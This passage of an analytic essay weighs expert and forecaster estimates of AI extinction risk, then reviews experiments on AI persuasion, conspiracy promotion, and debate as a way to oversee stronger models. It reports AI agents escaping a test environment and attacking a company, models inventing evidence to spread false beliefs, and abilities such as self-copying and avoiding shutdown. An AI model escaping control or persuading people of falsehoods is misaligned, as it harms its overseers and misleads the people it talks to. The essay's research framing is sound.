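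The answers are rough in other ways too. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts randomly assigns people different versions of the question, and all three versions had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023, which suggests the wording made little difference. But AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that in the 2022 survey the median was 10% for extinction or disempowerment because humans fail to control AI, and only 5% for the same outcomes from AI in general. The first risk is part of the second, so it can't be larger. Different people answered the two versions, and evidently few had a precise figure in mind.

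A low response rate matters if worried people are more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Self-selection can have large effects. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

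In the latest round of the survey, 51% of the respondents to all three versions gave a probability of at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, about 34% of the researchers AI Impacts invited would hold it. If they were three times as likely, 26% would. So the true median could easily be below 10%, but only very strong selection would make the survey badly misleading about whether a sizeable minority is worried. Selection may also work the other way on some questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at the leading companies, who now publish less.

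*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the question. Their answer matches the researchers' latest median, but it shouldn't make anyone more confident in that figure, because the models presumably learned from text that discusses these surveys. If so, they are like Goldman's followers, who repeat what the leader believes.

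### A mixed panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. "Expert" is a broad term here. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered a round in 2025 were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

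Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to directly cause the death of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. According to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the median expert forecast was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster forecast was 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

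These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts survey. The panel's question excludes a future in which AI takes control but kills few people, and includes one in which a billion die but humanity recovers. Experts give much higher probabilities to less extreme disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who considered 24 risks from AI. They thought that if business continued as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it cost $100 billion, so a headline about "catastrophe" could refer to anything from an accident that costs that much to the death of a tenth of humanity.

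### The 2022 tournament

Four years before that round, the institute had tested whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on various dangers. From June to October 2022 they forecast risks including nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They worked in teams over four stages and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so for distant dates the institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

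Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts on AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

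Only about 30 of the experts were AI experts, while 88 superforecasters answered these questions. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower risks, and the best fifth of the superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. But this is weak evidence for the lower figures. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small group that has discussed forecasting together for years.

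Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to together produce good predictions that both groups accepted, but "no amount of discussion could change minds on either side."

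### The adversarial collaboration

One explanation was that the two sides hadn't spent long enough on AI. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants, choosing them because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

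The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in which people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it read, wrote forecasts and talked. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

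The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Both expected powerful AI. The median sceptic thought it 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant said 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would have severe negative effects, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group gave 40%.

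The two groups also started from different comparisons, like the novice's in the previous section. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of species that died out when more intelligent ones arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

The groups looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet they expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

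### What the stalemate can show

In a comment on the institute's summary of the project, one reader argued that the result counts against the concerned side. He said long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so if careful people with good forecasting records study one and remain unpersuaded, its defenders should doubt it. He added that the concerned side had more reason to be biased, because if they were right, they would be among the most important people in history. Others replied that the institute had picked these sceptics for their scepticism and that their records came from short-range questions about geopolitics. He answered that superforecasters hadn't changed their minds in the 2022 tournament either, and nobody had chosen them for their views on AI.

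How much this should count depends on how likely the sceptics were to remain unconvinced even if the argument was sound. Suppose a novice thinks it is 50% likely to be sound. If people chosen for their doubts would remain unconvinced by a sound argument 80% of the time, and by an unsound one 95% of the time, their remaining unconvinced should lower her credence only to 46%. If superforecasters in general would remain unconvinced by a sound argument only 50% of the time, and by an unsound one also 95% of the time, her credence should fall to 34%. On these numbers, the tournament is better evidence, even though its participants spent less time on AI. But if superforecasters distrust every argument with many steps, they would reject a sound one nearly as often as an unsound one, and the result should barely change her credence.

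The concerned participants didn't change their minds either, which counts against the sceptics' case in the same way, though they may also have been hard to persuade whatever they heard. Another commenter pointed out that someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can say that nothing like it has happened before. So the concerned side's arguments may be longer because of the position it has to defend, not because of poor judgement, though this doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

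In the study, published in a journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), 80 hours of reading and discussion with informed opponents left capable people where they started. A weekend of reading is therefore unlikely to show a novice which side is right.

### The forecasters' record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's shorter-range questions that had known outcomes, 38 out of 172. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI achieved one in July 2025. On three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

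These four tests aren't independent, since much the same unexpected improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Multiplying their ratios, which would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1, would therefore overstate the evidence. A ratio between 2 and 4, about what any one test gives, is more reasonable.

Forecasters seem to have kept underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 its panel forecast how long the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's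 Mythos model.

Someone who was wrong about how fast AI would advance may still be right about the risk of extinction. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply do any human job, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters admitted that they had been completely wrong about timing, their estimate would still be lower than the 2% the experts gave without the assumption.

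The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in 2026 the panel's median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. An expert who underestimates how fast AI will progress probably also underestimates the risk, but correcting her forecast of progress wouldn't bring her estimate of the risk close to Irving's 50%.

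The errors could still reveal a more general fault. If superforecasters underestimated AI because they assume that the world changes slowly, the same assumption may be making their extinction forecasts too low. Their median for a catastrophe by 2100 has hardly changed, from 2.13% in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026, although AI advanced much faster in between than they had expected. (The two groups of superforecasters may not have been the same people.)

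But across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated how fast green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide would progress. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. The novice therefore has some reason to adjust the superforecasters' figures upwards, but no reason to believe whoever is most alarmed.

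### Deferring at a discount

Someone who suspects a group of bias might defer to it at a discount, by believing a smaller number than the group gives. Suppose a novice hears an estimate of 10% and thinks there is a 50% chance that the group would have said this whatever the truth was. Without its advice she would say 1%. Her credence should be:

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055

This discount moves her estimate toward her own prior, which can raise the estimate as well as lower it. If superforecasters say 0.38% and she applies the same discount, she should raise that to 0.69%. If she had started from the comparison with a more capable species, which gave her a prior of 67%, the same discount on the 10% would take her to about 39%. So she still has to choose a prior, which was the problem she hoped experts would solve. The more heavily she discounts them, the more her answer depends on that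 choice.

She can make a better adjustment by reading a group's reasons before she trusts its number. She can check which question the forecasters were answering, and whether they relied on a prediction that has since failed. She doesn't have to decide whether the reasons are good, though reading them may look like the Critical Thinking that Huemer advises against.

Hadshar's summary of the tournament teams' reasons lets a novice examine why forecasters thought extinction unlikely. Some doubted that AI would kill everyone because millions of people live in remote places and hunting them down wouldn't be worth the effort. That doesn't show that humans would stay in control, so a forecaster could give a very low figure for extinction and still worry about disempowerment. Others expected that people would see the danger and not let AI control critical systems, and a novice can follow whether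 that turns out to be true. Where forecasters assumed that AI would improve slowly, she already knows that it improved faster than most of them expected.

Some reasons also don't address the argument. A few teams wrote that AI systems won't have ill intent, but the usual argument for danger, like the story of King Midas, doesn't depend on ill intent. She can notice this, just as a listener could notice that the man who denied evolution hadn't answered the palaeontologist. But she can't tell from this how far to move the number, because those teams may have had better reasons too.

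### Is the risk more than negligible?

Huemer's rule implies fairly clearly that a novice should believe the risk is more than negligible. Every group's median is high enough to take seriously. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, and the institute says many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought their own figures worryingly high. Some individuals give much lower estimates, including one of 0.0005% by 2120 that Hadshar lists. But a consensus doesn't require unanimity, and a novice who dismissed the risk would be siding with a small minority of the people who have published estimates.

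### How large is it?

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Panel experts, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | 5% |
| Panel superforecasters, mid-2026 | The same | 2.4% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
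| Concerned participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe, by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | The same | 0.12% |

Different definitions explain some of this range, but the last two rows use the same one. Averaging doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the odds geometrically, another common method, gives 1.7%. Her choice of method would change her answer more than most arguments about AI could.

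So she should suspend judgement about the exact figure. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts how strong the evidence is that a disaster will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert might put the strength of the evidence at 5% for disaster and 60% for safety, leaving the other 35% undecided. The expert's estimate of the risk would then be a range from 5% to 40%, which, unlike a single figure, shows how little the expert knows.

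If the novice has to act, she can check whether a decision makes sense at both a 0.1% risk and a 20% risk. Many cheap precautions do. If the decision depends on which end of the range is right, she can't settle it by deferring to the experts.

### When might it arise?

How soon AI reaches a certain ability affects how soon a disaster could happen, but a forecast of the ability is not a forecast of disaster. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought there was a 50% chance by 2042 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team isn't sure why the answers are so far apart. If most members of the institute's panel ever agree this century that artificial general intelligence exists, the panel expects them to do so by about 2050, or 2047 according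 to the superforecasters.

Forecasts of when the catastrophe would happen differ just as widely. The panel experts' medians imply that only about 6% of this century's risk falls before 2030 and about 60% after 2050. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, however, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

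Much of the dispute depends on whether AI could speed up its own development. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them divided about that too. Under Huemer's rule, she should therefore suspend judgement about the date, which also means not assuming that the danger is decades away.

All the panel's risk forecasts predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, so a novice who defers should look for newer forecasts rather than treat these as settled.

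### What should people do?

Experts agree more about some responses to AI risk than about its size. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 69% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. When participants in the tournament divided an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among different risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, perhaps because they thought AI work was underfunded. A novice can reasonably support more safety research without settling on a probability, because most of these informed people support it too.

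Whether to defer to experts on slowing AI down is a harder question. In the 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But a bare majority falls short of the agreement Huemer requires, and people who favour slowing may disagree about how to do it. For example, Amodei wants companies to coordinate, while Irving thinks they could stop on their own.

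AI researchers are also experts on only part of the question of whether to slow AI down. Economists and political scientists know more about how much a slowdown would delay medicines and reduce incomes, and whether other countries would join it. The answer also depends on how much present benefit is worth giving up for a lower chance of disaster, which is partly a matter of values. Under Huemer's rule, the novice should suspend judgement on this question, as with gun control.

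## How well AI systems persuade and whether the truth has an advantage

AI systems now write many of the arguments the novice will meet, and even an expert could find them hard to judge. A person usually sends the best argument he can think of, but an AI system can write fifty, predict which one its reader is least likely to see through, and send only that one.

Suppose such a system is arguing that the accepted Egyptian chronology is wrong, and its reader is the Egyptologist who misses the flaw in a misleading argument 5% of the time. If each of the fifty arguments has an independent 5% chance of fooling her, the chance that at least one would do so is:

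1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

An honest system with fifty sound arguments would almost certainly have one that looked flawless to her, so an argument that looks flawless now has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.92, or about 1.1, instead of 18. It should raise her credence from 2% to 2.2%, rather than to 27%. She is hardly better off than the novice, whose ratio was 1.06. Even ten attempts would cut her ratio to 2.5.

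This assumes the fifty arguments are independent. If they are variations on five ideas, and she sees through either all the variations on an idea or none of them, the system has only a 23% chance of fooling her, and her ratio is 4.4. She can also show the argument to a colleague. The system chose it to fit her blind spots, so a colleague with different ones would still catch the flaw 95% of the time. The system would need to try about a thousand arguments to have a 92% chance of finding one that fools them both.

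The system also has to predict how she will react, because an argument picked at random would still fool her only 5% of the time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection on ordinary people. They trained a model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, had AI systems write 12 or 20 candidate replies for each turn of a conversation, and sent the one that scored highest. With freely available models, this moved opinions about 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale. With models that companies had already refined, it added only 0.6 points, perhaps because the candidates were too alike. Today's predictors therefore seem to fall well short of what the calculation assumes, though future ones could come closer.

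### Arguing for right and wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring a persuader's likelihood ratio directly. Participants received 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each. In the last conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, which was right for about half of the participants and wrong for the rest.

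In the first experiment, 123 students talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about a question they were unsure of. In the fourth, 263 adults talked with either GPT-5 or another participant about a question they felt confident about.

| Listener and persuader | Persuaded of a true answer | Persuaded of a false answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, GPT-4.5 | 76% | 82% | 0.93 |
| Confident, GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 1.24 |
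| Confident, another person | 65% | 33% | 1.97 |

With samples this small, the first ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.1, and the second from about 1 to 1.5. So when GPT-4.5 persuaded an unsure student, this was almost no evidence about whether its answer was right. Yet the students' average confidence rose from 21% before the last conversation to 76% after it, while the share of the time they were right went from 51% to 47%.

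The truth had a larger advantage when people argued than when GPT-5 did, and one reason seems to be that people are bad at defending what they don't believe. The researchers assigned positions at random, so about half the human persuaders had to argue against their own answer. They won 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. Those who argued for their own answer won 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to GPT-5's. If this holds up in larger samples, listeners detect falsehood partly from a speaker's difficulty in defending it, and an AI system that argues either side fluently removes that clue.

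Jones and colleagues chose questions so hard that their students did no better than guessing on average, so the students could not be expected to recognise good arguments about them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used easier questions in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by steering them to an assigned answer, right or wrong.

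People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55% when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders raised it to 78% and lowered it to 62%. Claude lowered accuracy by more percentage points than it raised it, but it also had more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct. In effect, it corrected 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and overturned 22% of those that would have been right, an advantage for the truth of about 1.9 to 1. For the human persuaders, the advantage was about 2.4 to 1.

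These two experiments fit what we would expect from the likelihood ratio. The truth has a modest advantage when listeners know something about the question, and little or none when they are guessing. In both experiments the advantage was smaller when an AI system did the arguing, although Jones and colleagues' sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

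In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. GPT-4 argued only for the accurate side, so the result, though encouraging, doesn't show whether the truth has an advantage.

The same researchers and several others have since tested whether AI can also promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued either for or against it. In a fact-check, about 91% of the theories were rated false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

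| AI system | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

Except where the researchers told GPT-4o to stay accurate, the systems were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, so belief fell by 14 points. The researchers had allowed it to invent evidence, as they had Claude, Gemini and Grok. Whether an AI system favours the truth can therefore depend more on how its developer trained it than on its listeners' judgement.

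The truth did have one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Accurate arguments seem more likely to make someone abandon a view altogether, while misleading ones more often persuade people that a view might contain some truth.

Under the instruction to use only accurate claims, GPT-4o refused to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it was less convincing than it had been without the instruction, but it still raised belief in it by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, like the critics in Fantl's example of the honorary degree.

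After each conversation in which the AI system had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to about six points below where it had started, which suggests that people can recover from a misleading argument if someone competent answers it. But the researchers also told participants that the first system had misled them, and this admission may explain much of the drop. In ordinary life, people who have just heard a misleading argument rarely hear a competent rebuttal or an admission that they were misled.

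### More claims than anyone can check

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran their selection test as part of a much larger experiment, later published in *Science*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI system for an average of about nine minutes. The researchers tried eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the system only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point.

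The systems were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but changed no more minds, so lying doesn't seem to be more persuasive in itself. The errors that persuasive models make seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. The danger is that these errors don't make listeners any less likely to be persuaded.

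A later study by the same lead researcher, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place.

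| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions (points) | How much further AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems also raised more than human canvassers in another experiment, in which listeners could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

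Speed explains most of the AI systems' advantage in changing opinions. They wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write short messages at a debater's pace, the systems did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. If checking each claim took three minutes, a listener would need nearly two hours to check all 37 claims from a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

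Listeners hardly noticed when claims were false. How strongly they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive.

This suggests that listeners are bad at checking facts, but it doesn't give a likelihood ratio for the conclusions, because most political positions aren't simply true or false. If the better-supported side of an issue has more true facts available, it could still have an advantage, even with listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones. But an AI system that makes up claims could offset that advantage, because it can always produce more.

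### Adding an opponent

In all these experiments the listener heard one side at a time. In 2018 the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed an alternative called debate, which was meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. In the version called consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions.

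An opponent might help the Egyptologist. Suppose the AI system defending the false chronology has a 92% chance of finding an argument that would fool her. Its opponent then points out the flaw, and she recognises it 80% of the time. The misleading argument therefore still convinces her only 0.92 × 0.2, or about 18%, of the time. When the argument is sound, the opponent has to invent a flaw, and she falls for it 20% of the time, so the argument still convinces her 80% of the time. An argument that still convinces her after the opponent's reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.184, or about 4.3. If she began undecided, she should be about 81% sure of its conclusion.

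So an opponent helps only if it is easier to convince the judge of a real flaw than of an imaginary one. If both were equally convincing, the ratio would go back to 1.1. The judge has to be able to recognise a real flaw once someone shows it to her, even if she couldn't have found it herself. This is easier with a misquoted inscription that she can look up than with a subtle misuse of statistics.

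Early experiments supported debate over consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three of them, by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), in which judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a consultant who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the human judges made many of their mistakes because consultants obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

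Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also let debaters do something like the fifty-argument trick. Each debater wrote several arguments about a story that the judge couldn't read, and a separate model chose the one it found most persuasive. The method worked best when that model was the same as the judge, so that the arguments were chosen to suit the judge's weaknesses. As one would expect, this made the debaters more successful, but it also made the judge more accurate, presumably because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection than the one with the wrong answer. Selecting arguments this way can therefore improve a judge's accuracy when there are two opposing persuaders, even if it would ruin the judge's accuracy when there is only one.

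A later experiment gives some support to this. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compares debating strategies that researchers selected for winning with strategies they selected for accuracy. The strategies selected for accuracy often did better on the questions used to select them. On new questions, though, the strategies selected for winning lost less accuracy in about 83% of the comparisons, and often matched or beat the others. With the largest set of questions, selecting for accuracy worked slightly better. So rewarding debaters for persuading the judge needn't reduce accuracy much, at least when both sides are trying to win.

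The most recent results depend on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges corrected themselves after hearing a debate, and those who were less confident benefited more. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the truth had an advantage except among unsure listeners. Hearing an opponent may therefore help most when listeners are unsure, which is also when a single persuader is most dangerous. Weaker AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate, and in some settings it made them less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports better results for AI judges but covers a narrower task, in which the judge scores a stronger model's answer after seeing a critic's argument.

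Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in skill widens. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker AI system could oversee a stronger one in four games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but the rate fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

### Arguments too long to check

An opponent can point out a flaw only if it can find one. Suppose the case for the false chronology is now a calculation with 100 steps, one of which contains a subtle mistake. The opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but it has time to check only ten steps, so it finds the mistake 10% of the time. Otherwise it has to guess, and its guess convinces the Egyptologist no more often than an imaginary flaw in a sound argument would. The misleading argument now survives about 68% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls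 from 4.3 to about 1.2, so the opponent is almost no use to her even though it is as honest as before.

Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It is worst when the system that wrote the argument doesn't know where the mistake is either, because then questioning it won't help. The judge could ask about any step and hear a reasonable answer, since 99 of the 100 steps are correct.

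A person could reject any argument that is too long to check, but she would miss some true conclusions. Geologists' case for continental drift combined many kinds of evidence, and no short argument would have conveyed all of it. She would do better to ask for shorter arguments that reach the same conclusion in different ways. An opponent can examine each one separately if an error in one wouldn't affect the others. Some true claims have no short proof, and for those she may have to keep her prior belief or rely on people who have had time to check every step.

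Limits on length might also help in ordinary conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI systems down and shortened their messages, the systems lost their advantage over debaters. But the researchers didn't test whether true arguments lost less persuasive power than false ones, so the limits may have made the systems less persuasive in general.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their listeners again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The extra donations to Save the Children didn't last either. When listeners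 received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Talking to an AI system every day might renew the effect before it fades, but none of these experiments tested months of repeated persuasion. We also don't know whether false beliefs fade faster than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had to correct the conspiracy theories straight after promoting them, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't measure how long the beliefs would have lasted.

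### Warned and expert listeners

Jones and colleagues warned their participants that the adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically, but GPT-4.5 still persuaded 79% of the unsure students. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful." Agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while agreement with its right answers didn't fall significantly. People who had firmly rejected one of its wrong answers also agreed with it less often afterwards, so they may have used the questions they knew about to judge its reliability on the others.

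These warnings were mild. The researchers did not tell listeners beforehand that the adviser would argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true, which is what someone practising refusal assumes. They also did not ask anyone to resolve in advance not to be persuaded. The experiments therefore show how persuadable people are by default, but not whether someone who has decided to refuse could keep refusing through a fourteen-minute conversation.

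The experiments also presumably included few specialists in the topics discussed, since the listeners were students and people who take online surveys. In the conspiracy experiments, more educated people changed their beliefs slightly less, and people with more trust in AI changed theirs more, in both directions. We can't infer from either result how often an AI system could fool an Egyptologist about Egypt. If her likelihood ratio stayed near 18 against the best argument an AI system could find, everyone else could still rely on her verdict. If it fell close to 1.1, they would have much less reason to believe her when she said that a new argument had convinced her.

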